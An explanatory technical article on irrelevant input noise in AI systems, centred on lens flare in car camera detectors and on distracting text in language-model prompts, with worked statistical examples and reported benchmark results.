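# Irrelevant input noise in AI systems: lens flare, safety margins and human deciders

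## What is input noise that says nothing about the outcome?

Irrelevant input noise is an error in a model's input that carries no information about the outcome the model has to predict. Every sensor produces some. Microphones hiss, thermometer readings jitter, and cameras suffer from lens flare, which is stray light that scatters or reflects inside the lens and lands on the sensor as haze, streaks or ghost images. This noise is often harmless. An app that sorts holiday photographs can misfile a few flared ones without much harm, but the same flare matters more in a car that relies on its camera to decide when to brake.

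Suppose a car's software uses a front camera to detect pedestrians. In one frame, a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead with the sun low behind her, and a streak of lens flare runs across the part of the picture where she appears. The flare doesn't affect whether she is there, but it does change the picture the software has to use to detect her.

### The definition

Four symbols make this exact. Y is the outcome: 1 if a pedestrian is in the road, 0 if not. X is the true input, the image that a perfectly clean lens would have delivered at that moment. N is the noise, in this case the pattern of stray light. X′ is the image that the camera actually recorded, and some function g produces it from the other two:

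X′ = g(X, N), with N independent of Y given X.

"Independent given X" means p(y | x, n) = p(y | x). Someone who already had the clean image would learn nothing more about the pedestrian from knowing where the flare fell.

Epidemiologists have long worked with the same condition, which they call non-differential error. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, apply it to diet diaries, in which people record what they eat somewhat inaccurately. The error is non-differential if the diary adds no information about a person's risk of disease once the true diet is known. It becomes differential if, say, patients who already have the disease remember their meals differently from healthy people, because the error then provides information about the diagnosis. In machine learning, *VJEPA* (2026) uses the same kind of condition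 for models that predict an internal representation of the next observation rather than the observation itself. It defines a nuisance as a part of the observation that provides no information about the future target once the signal is known.

Other definitions leave out "given X". Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as anything that affects the data but is independent of the outcome, or I(Y; N) = 0. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. They prove that one can always write the observed data as a function of the outcome and a nuisance independent of it. A nuisance can include the colour of the pedestrian's coat and the angle of the camera. Noise such as lens flare is a narrower category because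 it includes only errors in the data, and the colour of the coat is not an error.

Noise can be independent of the outcome given the clean input X without being independent of it overall, and the reverse is also possible. *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Willems and colleagues, 2026) points out that traffic lights are themselves sources of lens flare. If the outcome to predict is whether there is a traffic light, flare and outcome are correlated. They are still independent given the clean image, because it already shows the light and the flare adds nothing. In a cipher, by contrast, the key alone carries no information about the message, but the key and the coded text together reveal all of it. The definition includes "given X" because a variable can be independent of the outcome and still add to what the input reveals.

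Nobody can photograph the same instant through the same lens both with and without flare, so X is normally unavailable. Ma and colleagues started with ordinary driving images and added flare by computer, which gave them both X and X′ for every scene. They chose daytime or night-time flare patterns according to the image's brightness and placed the flare at random. The independence condition therefore held by construction, because the positions of cars and pedestrians could affect the flare only through the image's brightness. On a real road the condition is an assumption, though a fairly safe one for flare.

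### Why zero correlation is not enough

Noise can be uncorrelated with the outcome and still carry information about it, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. The common description of irrelevant noise as "uncorrelated with the outcome" is therefore too weak if taken literally. Suppose Y is 1 when a pedestrian is in view and 0 otherwise, and a fault shifts the brightness of one patch of the image by an amount N. With no pedestrian in view, the shift is always 0. With a pedestrian in view, it is +1 or −1, each half the time. The average shift is 0 either way, so the covariance E[NY] − E[N]E[Y] is 0, and so is the correlation. Yet N² = Y, so a model that can square a number, which a neural network can easily learn to do, could tell from the shift alone whether a pedestrian is in view.

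Independence rules this out because it requires the whole distribution of N, not just its average, to be the same whether or not the pedestrian is there. (For two yes-or-no variables, zero correlation does imply independence.) Most people who say "uncorrelated noise" mean independent noise, and the phrase is harmless when they do.

### What the noise can and cannot do to the information

Noise that meets the definition can take information about the outcome out of the image but cannot put any in. Since N has no link to Y except through X, the variables form a chain, Y → X → X′, and a standard result called the data-processing inequality applies:

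I(Y; X′) ≤ I(Y; X).

Processing data, randomly or not, cannot add information about the outcome, but it can preserve all the information that was there. For example, lens flare over an empty patch of sky removes no information about the pedestrian.

The inequality limits how well the best possible reader of the image could do, and a real detector may do much worse. *FlareX* (2025), a paper on flare removal, shows example images in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles under flare but found them after software had removed it. The software computed the cleaned image from the flared one, so by the same inequality it cannot have added information about those particular vehicles. The evidence must still have been in the flared image, in a form the detector did not use. These are a few chosen pictures, so they don't show how often this happens. Flare can destroy the evidence, as when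 it saturates the sensor, but these examples show that it can also leave the evidence in place and make it harder to use.

The inequality also holds only on average over many frames. In a single frame, flare may happen to brighten a pedestrian against a dark background and make her easier to detect.

### Four things it is not

Wrong labels are errors in the answer rather than in the image, as when an annotator marks a pedestrian as a traffic sign. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018), written for epidemiologists, similarly treats error in the recorded outcome separately from error in the exposure. Wrong labels do harm during training or later by distorting a test score, while flare can do harm in any frame the model processes, including after training. A test of flare has to keep label problems out, and Ma and colleagues deliberately avoided datasets whose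 labels come from radar or from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Those sensors can register objects that the camera image does not show, and a detector that misses such an object has not failed because of flare.

A systematic bias pushes every reading the same way, as when a camera records each frame too dark. Keogh and White write the simplest form as a constant shift added to every measurement. Averaging repeated readings does not remove the shift, but an engineer who knows its size can subtract it. The same correction is not possible for a streak whose position changes at every bend in the road. The formula above does not by itself exclude a constant shift, since a constant is independent of everything. The word "noise" excludes it, because it means that N varies by chance.

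Spurious correlation is perhaps the easiest concept to confuse with irrelevant noise, because both involve something in the image that does not cause the outcome. But a spurious feature is correlated with the outcome in the training data, so the model learns to rely on it. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around unreliable models, gives the example of a model that labels dogs in snow as wolves because of the background. The snow is not an error, since the camera correctly recorded what was there. Irrelevant noise can still become a spurious correlation. Achille and Soatto warn of classifiers that overfit to accidental links between nuisances and labels, and any finite set of training images will contain some, even if flare and pedestrians are independent in the world.

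Deliberately crafted inputs are the last of the four. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a sticker on a railway platform that makes a driverless train's model report an obstacle. Light can serve the same purpose. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) reports glare and lens flare in a driver-assistance camera's images when experimenters aimed light at it. This flare is physically the same as accidental flare, and it even meets the independence condition if the attacker knows only what the scene shows. The odds of an error change, however, because an attacker looks for the detector's weak points, whereas sunlight falls on the lens regardless of them. Error rates from accidental flare are therefore a poor guide to error rates from aimed flare. The chapter gives the example of a model that is 99.99 percent accurate in ordinary tests and mostly wrong under attack.

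### The vocabulary of detection

A detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of objects. For each object, it gives a class ("person", "car"), a box that marks the position, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. After engineers calibrate the score against known cases, it sometimes comes close to the probability that the object is real, but a detection with a high score can still be wrong.

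The system then discards any reported object whose confidence score is below a cut-off called the detection threshold. A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the system fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an object that isn't there. Flare can cause either. *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources* (2023) ran YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on pictures with flare. Streaks across a chair and a motorcycle led to misses, and the detector reported reflected flare as a car in one picture and a traffic light in another.

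Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of missed detection. In the milder kind, the detector produces a candidate for the pedestrian, but flare has pushed its score below the threshold. In the worse kind, the detector produces no candidate, so adjusting scores or thresholds cannot recover the detection. The milder kind can be brief. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on detection in video, uses the term "detector flicker" for cases where a still-visible object scores well in one frame and drops below the threshold in the next, for instance because the lighting changed.

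An invented example shows why lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the pedestrian scores 0.70 in the clean image and 0.42 under the streak, and a ghost image elsewhere in the frame scores 0.45. With the threshold at 0.50, the system discards both and misses the pedestrian. At 0.40, it reports both, and the car may brake for the ghost. No threshold can keep the pedestrian and discard the ghost, because the ghost scores higher.

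Engineers describe this trade-off over many images with two fractions. Recall is the share of real objects that the system reports, so every miss lowers it. Precision is the share of reports that correspond to a real object, so every false alarm lowers it. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. For one comparison, Ma and colleagues set the threshold so that precision was 0.7, which means that three in ten reported cars did not match a real one. This is a sensible way to compare detectors on an equal footing, but precision and recall alone are not enough to decide whether anyone should drive with a system at that setting.

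### How often, and at what cost

Whether a source of noise matters in a given use depends on how often it changes a decision and how serious the consequences of a changed decision are.

The amount of flare in an image doesn't determine its effect on the car's decisions. Flare can cover a third of a frame without changing what the car does, while a thin streak in the wrong place can lead to a different action. To estimate how often flare changes the car's action, multiply the share of frames with flare by the share of those in which it changes the detector's report, and then by the share of changed reports that lead to a different action. This overall average can mislead. *Planning for Mistakes* warns against treating a model's errors as random draws, because the same input usually produces the same error and errors cluster on particular kinds of input. Errors from flare would cluster where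 there is strong light and a dusty or scratched lens. A driver who commutes into the evening sun will encounter far more of them than average, at a time when the sun may also be dazzling other people on the road.

Two errors by the same model can differ greatly in the harm they do. In the chapter's example of a driverless train, a model uses a camera to watch the doors. The doors may close on a passenger the model misses, while a report of a passenger who isn't there makes the train leave late. In another of the chapter's examples, an email program suggests replies, and a poor suggestion usually takes only a moment of the user's attention. It also matters whether the harm can be undone. A user can correct a thermostat set to the wrong temperature and be comfortable again within minutes, but nobody can undo a death in a collision.

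## What does such noise do to a model, in training and in use?

Noise can enter a model's training examples, the inputs it receives in use, or both, and the consequences differ. A straight-line model with one input is enough to show how.

### Noisy training data weakens the learned relationship

Suppose a town's electricity demand rises in hot weather because people switch on air conditioning. Let X be the outdoor temperature in degrees above its average, and Y be demand in megawatts above its average. The true relationship is Y = βX + ε with slope β = 0.5, so each extra degree adds half a megawatt. The term ε is everything else that affects demand. A cheap thermometer records X′ = X + N, where the noise N averages zero and is independent of both X and ε.

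The usual way to fit a line, least squares, picks the slope with the smallest average squared error. Given plenty of data, the slope it finds for the recorded temperature is

cov(X′, Y) / var(X′).

The top of the fraction is the covariance of X + N with βX + ε. Since N has no link to X or ε, and ε has none to X, only β var(X) remains. The bottom is var(X) + var(N), because the variances of independent quantities add. The learned slope is therefore λβ, where

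λ = var(X) / (var(X) + var(N)).

If the true temperature has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, λ is 4/5 and the learned slope is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Collecting more readings from the same thermometer doesn't help, because the estimate just converges to 0.40. Noise in the recorded demand, by contrast, would make the estimate less precise but leave its average at 0.5.

A slope of 0.40 is wrong for a researcher who wants to know how much a real degree of warming changes demand, but it is the better slope for predicting demand from this thermometer. When the thermometer reads 5 degrees above average, part of that is usually positive error, and the best straight-line estimate of the true temperature is only 4 degrees above average. Those 4 degrees imply 2 extra megawatts of demand, which is what a slope of 0.40 gives for a reading of 5.

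The weakening also depends on how the noise arises. If a study assigns every household the temperature at the nearest weather station, the true temperatures scatter around the recorded one. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and under it least squares gives the right slope on average. In a model with several inputs, noise in one input can also shift weight to another. If humidity tends to rise with temperature and the thermometer is noisy, the fitted weight on humidity includes part of the effect of heat.

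### A small dataset can make noise look informative

A model trained on unlimited data learns the slope of 0.40. Training on little data causes a different problem, because irrelevant features will match the outcome by accident.

Suppose a model is trained on ten images, some with a pedestrian and some without, and can use 10,000 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with pedestrians, such as whether a particular patch of the frame is brighter than usual. If each feature behaves like a coin toss, the chance that it matches the label in all ten images is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about ten features will match perfectly. A model that relies on one of them makes no errors on the training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. With twenty training images, the expected number of perfect matches falls to about 0.01.

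Neural networks are prone to overfitting to noise because they can combine features in so many ways. The 2019 tutorial *The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting* attributes overfitting in deep networks to their huge number of weights when training data are too scarce. The resulting model memorises its training examples, including their noise.

Networks can be confident for reasons that make no sense to a person. The World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* (2021) describes models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, that made confident predictions with 95 percent of the image missing. One network classified traffic lights and street signs from backgrounds, edges or patterns of sky. Such backgrounds may occur with the label throughout a dataset, which would make them spurious correlations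 rather than accidents of a small sample. This is therefore only indirect evidence of memorised noise.

### Noise added on purpose can smooth the model

Engineers sometimes add noise to training inputs deliberately, and a result that Bishop proved in 1995 explains why this can work. Let f be the model's output for an input x, and let N be small random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A Taylor expansion approximates the output for the noisy input:

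f(x + N) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)N + ½f″(x)N².

Putting this into the squared error (f(x + N) − y)², averaging over the noise and dropping the smallest terms leaves

(f(x) − y)² + σ²f′(x)² + σ²(f(x) − y)f″(x).

The first term is the ordinary error on the clean input. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) notes that the last term vanishes when the model fits its training points. The remaining term penalises f′(x)², the squared steepness of the function around each training point. Training on noisy inputs is therefore nearly the same as training on clean ones with a penalty for steepness, which is known as Tikhonov regularisation. *Quantum machine learning* (2017), a review that also covers the classical result, explains that "neighbouring inputs are encouraged to have similar outputs."

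For a straight line with slope b, the steepness is b. In the electricity example, training on noisy readings minimises 4(0.5 − b)² + b², apart from the error due to ε. The minimum is at b = 0.40, so the weakened slope and the smoothing are the same effect. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) derives a related penalty for a class of nonlinear models, with weights that depend on the model's features and the variance of the noise.

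The penalty helps when the fitted function is too steep, as it often is when a model has memorised chance details of its training data. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) describes regularisation as most useful where samples are few or heavily contaminated. If the inputs are uncorrelated, noise of variance 1 leaves 80 percent of the slope on an input with variance 4, but only 9 percent on one with variance 0.1. A model trained with this noise would therefore rely much less on some faint variation in the sky. It would also lose any real information that the variation carried, so too much noise makes a model worse.

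Another advantage of deliberate noise is that the engineer can draw it afresh each time the model sees an image, so no fixed pattern stays attached to the label. A streak of flare in a stored photograph is the same on every pass, and a model can memorise it. Bishop's approximation also assumes small noise, so it is of little use for a streak that saturates part of the frame.

### Noise met for the first time in use does more harm

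Compare two models of electricity demand. One learned from a perfect thermometer and has the true slope of 0.5, while the other learned from the noisy one and has a slope of 0.40. Both now have to work with noisy readings. A model with slope b predicts b(X + N), so the noise adds

var(X)(0.5 − b)² + var(N)b²

to its average squared error. For the model trained on clean data, that comes to 0 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. For the model trained on noisy data, it is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.16 = 0.20. No other slope does better than 0.20, because that much error comes from information the thermometer has lost.

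The gap widens quickly as the noise grows:

| Variance of the noise in use | Added error, trained on clean inputs | Added error, trained on equally noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

A model that ignored the thermometer and always predicted average demand would have an added error of 1.00. Once the noise varies more than the temperature does, the clean-trained model does worse than that because it still treats every reading as exact. The model trained on matching noise never does worse than ignoring the input, but its slope is too shallow for clean readings, which gives it an added error of 0.04 on them.

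A few noisy examples in the training data barely help a model this simple. If one reading in a hundred has noise of variance 1, least squares gives a slope of about 0.499. The added error on those noisy readings is 0.249, almost the same as with no noisy examples in training. A neural network can do better if it learns to recognise the affected inputs and handle them differently, but it needs enough of them to learn from. Flare is rare in most driving footage, so a detector trained on it is closer to the model trained on clean data.

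### Errors that do not average out

In a linear model, noise that averages zero produces output errors that average zero. This no longer holds when the function is curved. Suppose a car estimates a pedestrian's distance in metres by dividing 1,200 by her height in pixels. At a height of 20 pixels, she is 60 metres away. If noise makes the measured height 4 pixels too large or too small, equally often, the estimates are 50 and 75 metres. Their average is 62.5 metres, so unbiased errors in height make her seem farther away on average than she is. To a first approximation, the shift is ½f″(x)σ², where f″ is the function's curvature and σ² is the variance of the noise. The average output rises where the function curves upward and falls where it curves downward.

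A detection threshold is a more abrupt nonlinearity. Suppose a pedestrian's confidence score is 0.70 in a clean frame, and flare raises or lowers it by 0.25 with equal probability. Her average score is still 0.70, but with a threshold of 0.50 the system misses her half the time, when her score falls to 0.45. Scoring 0.95 the rest of the time doesn't make up for those misses. How often this happens in practice depends on how common large shifts are (the tail of the noise distribution).

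Average accuracy can hide changes in individual decisions. Suppose a detector is right on 900 of 1,000 clean frames, and flare makes 30 of its correct answers wrong and 30 of its wrong answers right. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, but 60 decisions have changed.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the flip probability to measure how unstable a model's predictions are across a sequence of slightly altered images. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) gives it as P(f(xₜ) ≠ f(xₜ₋₁)), the probability that the prediction changes from one frame to the next. Changes from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and between two wrong answers all count equally, so the flip probability has to be read alongside accuracy.

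### What image corruption does to current models

The same work introduced ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of how vision models cope with damaged pictures. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather and compression effects, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Models may not be trained on these corruptions, because the test was designed to measure the mismatch in the electricity example, where models learned from clean inputs and then had to work with noisy ones.

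Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that current models train on enormous collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur and compression, so a good score on ImageNet-C may just mean that the model has seen such damage before. They built six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as cutting the picture into bent vertical lines or covering it with patches of other images, and tested 58 vision models on sorting the distorted pictures into 16 classes.

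In their most informative experiment, Li and colleagues tested one large model before and after additional training on the distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 percent on the vertical lines and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on the pictures covered in patches, but fell from 99.8 to 99.2 percent on undistorted pictures. As with the two thermometers, a large gain on noisy inputs came with a small loss on clean ones. The gain also shows that much of the original error came from unfamiliarity, since the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them. Li and colleagues don't offer the extra training as a general remedy. They suspect that the model reached its high scores through features no person would use.

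Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They found that the models were generally not robust to nine categories of common edits, such as brightness changes and JPEG compression, and that these edits made the programs that relied on those numbers less accurate.

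How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much a model's accuracy will fall. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, under 133 corrupted settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. Depending on the model, about 64 to 90 percent of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy by no more than one point, but the worst setting lowered one model's accuracy by 34 points. An average over all the settings would hide these large losses, which an engineer needs to know about.

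The losses were much smaller on a second test, MMMU-Pro, because the models could answer many of its questions from the text. Removing the picture lowered their scores by only 7 to 17 points there, compared with 44 to 51 on MMBench. The electricity model behaves the same way. Noise adds var(N)b² to its error, so even a very noisy input can add little error if it barely affects the output. Averaged over all settings, one of the smaller models, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored slightly better on MMMU-Pro with corrupted pictures than with clean ones. With 532 questions, that may be chance, and the average doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

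### Irrelevant sentences in a question

Language models also receive input that has no bearing on the answer, such as old chat messages or documents that a search returned by mistake. Researchers imitate this by adding irrelevant text to a question whose answer they know. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces an example from earlier work by Shi and colleagues. The task is to find Jessica's current age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. A model correctly answered 24, but failed after the experimenters inserted a sentence about the age of Claire's father.

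Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, measured how a single irrelevant clause affected accuracy on 5,000 school maths problems. Accuracy fell from 95.0 to 78.0 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and from 85.9 to 55.6 percent for Google's smaller Gemma-2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues had earlier reported drops of up to 65 percent from such clauses.

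A language model proposed three of these clauses for each problem template, and a person picked one that was plausible enough to distract, so they are closer to crafted inputs than to accidental noise. The controls better show the effect of harmless clutter. A neutral clause containing the same numbers lowered Llama's score by 5.2 points, and one without any digits lowered it by 1.0. Extra length alone hardly mattered, and the damage came mostly from text that looked as if it belonged in the calculation. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they placed a target problem among others and told five open models to answer only that one. For the same number of extra problems, those that resembled the target did more damage than the rest in maths, and especially in analogy puzzles. Resemblance did no such harm in questions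 about a chain of linked facts, because the names in the question showed which chain mattered.

Qu and Gomes traced the failure to the stage at which the model plans which operations to perform. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, carried material from the irrelevant clause into that plan. Doubling the output of 134 heads that counteracted the wrong plan corrected 51 percent of the failed problems. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads corrected 19 percent, so part of the recovery did not depend on which heads were chosen.

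Text unrelated to the question can still shift a model's output. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, placed the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". The model's raw score for "Berlin" fell by 1.1, which cuts its odds to about a third against any rival whose score stays the same. In the five small models they studied, some attention heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence. Those heads then contributed more to words related to computers and less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on four other tasks.

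In models that reason at length before answering, noise can shorten the reasoning even when the score doesn't change. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before each problem. On 400 olympiad maths problems, the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8 to 64.0 percent, and its reasoning became about half as long. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with or without the passages, but its reasoning was about 16 percent shorter with them.

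The missing part was largely checking. In a follow-up with another model, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens (word fragments) from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write that stretch again. Without added text, the model ended its reasoning there in 21 percent of cases. With 16,000 tokens of added text, it did so in 46 percent. The reasoning mentioned Shakespeare only briefly, to dismiss it as irrelevant, and showed no signs of confusion.

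### Are stronger models less affected?

Within a model family, irrelevant text sometimes affects larger models less. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports tests of Llama-2, a much older family, on maths problems with irrelevant numbers added. On complex problems, only the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), clearly got worse. On simple problems, size made no consistent difference.

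Size and strength predict losses less well across model families. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents to questions from 11 datasets. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest model they tested, lost 9.0 percent of its average score, slightly more than the 7.6 percent lost by the cheaper Gemini-2.5-Flash. DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, lost 25.3 percent, while a model with 4 billion parameters lost 22.6 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model had the largest loss, 64.2 percent, but that figure is inflated because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. The model's score on one tool-use test had dropped from 10.2 to 1.7. With an ordinary average, its loss is about 25 percent and Gemini-2.5-Pro's is about 7.5 percent.

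Models that do equally well on clean questions can differ in how robust they are to noise. In the Shakespeare experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b scored within a point of each other on the clean olympiad problems, but with noise added, one lost 4.0 points and the other 9.8. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest clean score and lost the least, 2.5 points.

For images, size seems to help even less. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each suffered severe losses in 3.8 percent of settings, and the larger version's worst case was more severe. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

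None of these experiments includes the most capable models available in October 2026, which may do better. But a model that copes well with one kind of noise may still do badly with another. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b lost 2.9 points when Lee and colleagues added a random document and 20.7 points when Rodionov and colleagues added Shakespeare.

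## How does lens flare change what a detector reports?

A lens forms a sharp picture by sending the light from each point in the scene to one point on the sensor. If even a tiny share of the light from the sun or a headlight lands elsewhere on the sensor, it can be brighter than the image of a pedestrian.

### From the lens to the sensor

Light strays inside a lens in two ways, which Ma and colleagues call reflection and scattering.

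Ghost images form when light reflects between the surfaces inside a lens. A camera lens is a stack of glass elements, and every surface reflects some of the light that reaches it. Ordinary uncoated glass, with a refractive index of 1.5, reflects ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))², or 4 percent, at each surface. Light that reflects once heads back out of the lens, but if it reflects again off a surface further forward, it travels towards the sensor and arrives in the wrong place, often as a disc or a polygon. A lens with six separate elements has twelve surfaces, which make 66 pairs that can each form a ghost.

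Manufacturers coat the glass to weaken these reflections, but *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources* notes that coatings suppress flare only partly. If a coating cuts each reflection to 0.5 percent, light that reflects twice still keeps 1/40,000 of its strength. The disc of the midday sun is several hundred thousand times as bright as a sunlit road, so a perfectly focused ghost of the sun would be brighter than the road. Most ghosts are out of focus, which spreads their light and makes them fainter.

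Scattering comes from dust, grease and fine scratches, which deflect light in many directions and add haze or streaks to the image. Cleaning the lens reduces scattering but, as *FlareX* points out, not reflections between the lens elements. Cleaning also can't remove scratches, so scattering is likely to be worse in cameras on older cars.

The light source can be just outside the frame and still cause flare. Its distance matters too. The light that reaches the lens from a lamp is

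E = I cos θ / d²,

where I is the lamp's intensity, θ is the angle between the incoming light and the direction in which the camera points, and d is the distance. At the same angle, a street lamp 10 metres away delivers four times as much light as one 20 metres away. For a moving car, flare from lamps therefore comes and goes. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) picks out night drives through Zurich from a widely used driving dataset, in which flare arrives in regular bursts as the car passes under each lamp. (An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames.)

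Haze lowers contrast, and enough of it erases detail. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a pixel value of 60 and the road behind her 100, on a scale that ends at 255. The difference divided by the sum, a common measure of contrast, is 40/160, or 0.25. Haze that adds 100 to both values leaves the difference at 40 but reduces the contrast to 40/360, or 0.11. Haze that adds 200 would bring the values to 260 and 300, both off the scale, so the camera would record 255 for each and the pedestrian's outline would be missing from that frame.

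Yahiaoui, Uřičář and colleagues (2020) write in *Let the sunshine in* that sun glare harms the software behind cars' surround-view cameras by causing this over-exposure. A camera can shorten its exposure, but that darkens the rest of the image, and a pedestrian in the shade may then be hard to tell from the background.

### From the pixels to the confidence score

The first layers of a neural detector respond to simple local patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these responses into larger features, such as wheels or limbs. Haze weakens the response to real edges, while the rim of a ghost creates an edge where the scene has none. Coloured light changes the responses to colour. The later layers therefore receive combinations of responses that were rare or absent in training.

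The detector's last step is to convert its total evidence for an object, z, into a confidence score, commonly with the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same loss of evidence lowers some scores much more than others. If flare lowers z by 2, a car that scored 0.98 drops to 0.87, but one that scored 0.70 drops to 0.24. With a detection threshold of 0.50, the system still reports the first car but misses the second. The distance between an object's usual score and the threshold is its score margin. Distant, blurred or half-hidden objects tend to have small margins even in good light.

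Ma and colleagues compared the change in an object's pixels with the change in its score and found many objects that did not fit the expected pattern. The change in score also depended on where the flare lay relative to the object and whether something already hid part of the object. Changes in the features of a neural network trained for this purpose were a better guide to the change in score than changes in the pixels.

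Flare can cause false alarms by creating features that resemble an object. Ma and colleagues note that a detector may mistake flare for a vehicle because cars at night often appear as pairs of bright spots. Flare can also make a detector mislabel an object it has found. In one example picture in *FlareX*, a detector labelled bicycles as motorcycles until software removed the flare.

Flare seems to do much of its damage in the parts of the image it covers. *LightsOut* (2025) reports that better flare removal improved the results of YOLOv11, a recent detector, particularly for objects in those areas.

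### A car with its emergency lights off and on

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements of a detector's score under real lights. They wanted to know whether flashing emergency lights could help explain why Teslas on Autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof, first with the lights off and then with them on, and ran object detectors on every frame.

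In the first experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with red and blue lights off and 15 seconds with them on. Feldman and colleagues used four detectors: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those from YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes fell below 0.4.

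In two frames of a longer Tesla recording, SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Feldman and colleagues chose these frames because of their scores, to compare the colours in them, so they show how far the score can fall but not how far it usually falls.

The effect also appeared with cameras other than Tesla's. Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with blue lights on seven driver-assistance systems: the Tesla, a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C", and five devices sold separately, from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They added a Samsung phone for comparison. SSD's scores became unstable and fell below 0.4 on footage from the driver-assistance cameras and the phone, although in some recordings they weren't entirely steady even with the lights off.

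The timing of the swings links them to the lights. Feldman and colleagues broke the scores from AZDOME footage down into their component frequencies. With the lights on, all four detectors showed a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, which was absent with the lights off. A light sensor pointed at the same lights in a laboratory showed a peak at the same frequency. At AZDOME's 24 frames per second, one cycle lasts about 18 frames, so the score does not just flicker from one frame to the next.

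How far the detectors' scores fell depended heavily on the lights. There were two sets of lights, each with seven flash patterns. Faster R-CNN gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in about 90 percent of frames under the blue set, but about 20 percent of its scores were below 0.4 under the red and blue set. Colour alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because blue, yellow and red lights all made scores vary widely in a separate test. The two sets were different products and may also have differed in brightness or in how they flashed.

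Object trackers link detections across frames so that software can follow one car. When Feldman and colleagues added three published trackers (OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack) to Faster R-CNN, the car's score swung just as before. These trackers match each new detection to earlier ones, so they have nothing to match when the detector misses the car. Driving software could also be written to remember a car for a second or so after seeing it, but the experiment did not test that.

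Feldman and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time with the phone camera. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN.

| Condition | Values tested | Result with the emergency lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding light | Ten stages from daylight to darkness | Wider swings in the dark |
| Distance | 3 to 30 metres | Highest average score at 10 metres, lower on either side |
| Shutter speed | 1/500 to 1/30 second | Wider swings at slower speeds |
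| Sensor sensitivity (ISO) | 300 to 3,200 | Narrower swings at higher settings |
| Frame rate | 24 to 120 frames per second | No change |
| Viewing angle | Five angles | Swings at all of them, smallest at one oblique angle |
| Colour of the car | White, silver, yellow, red | Same 1.3-cycle rhythm for all |

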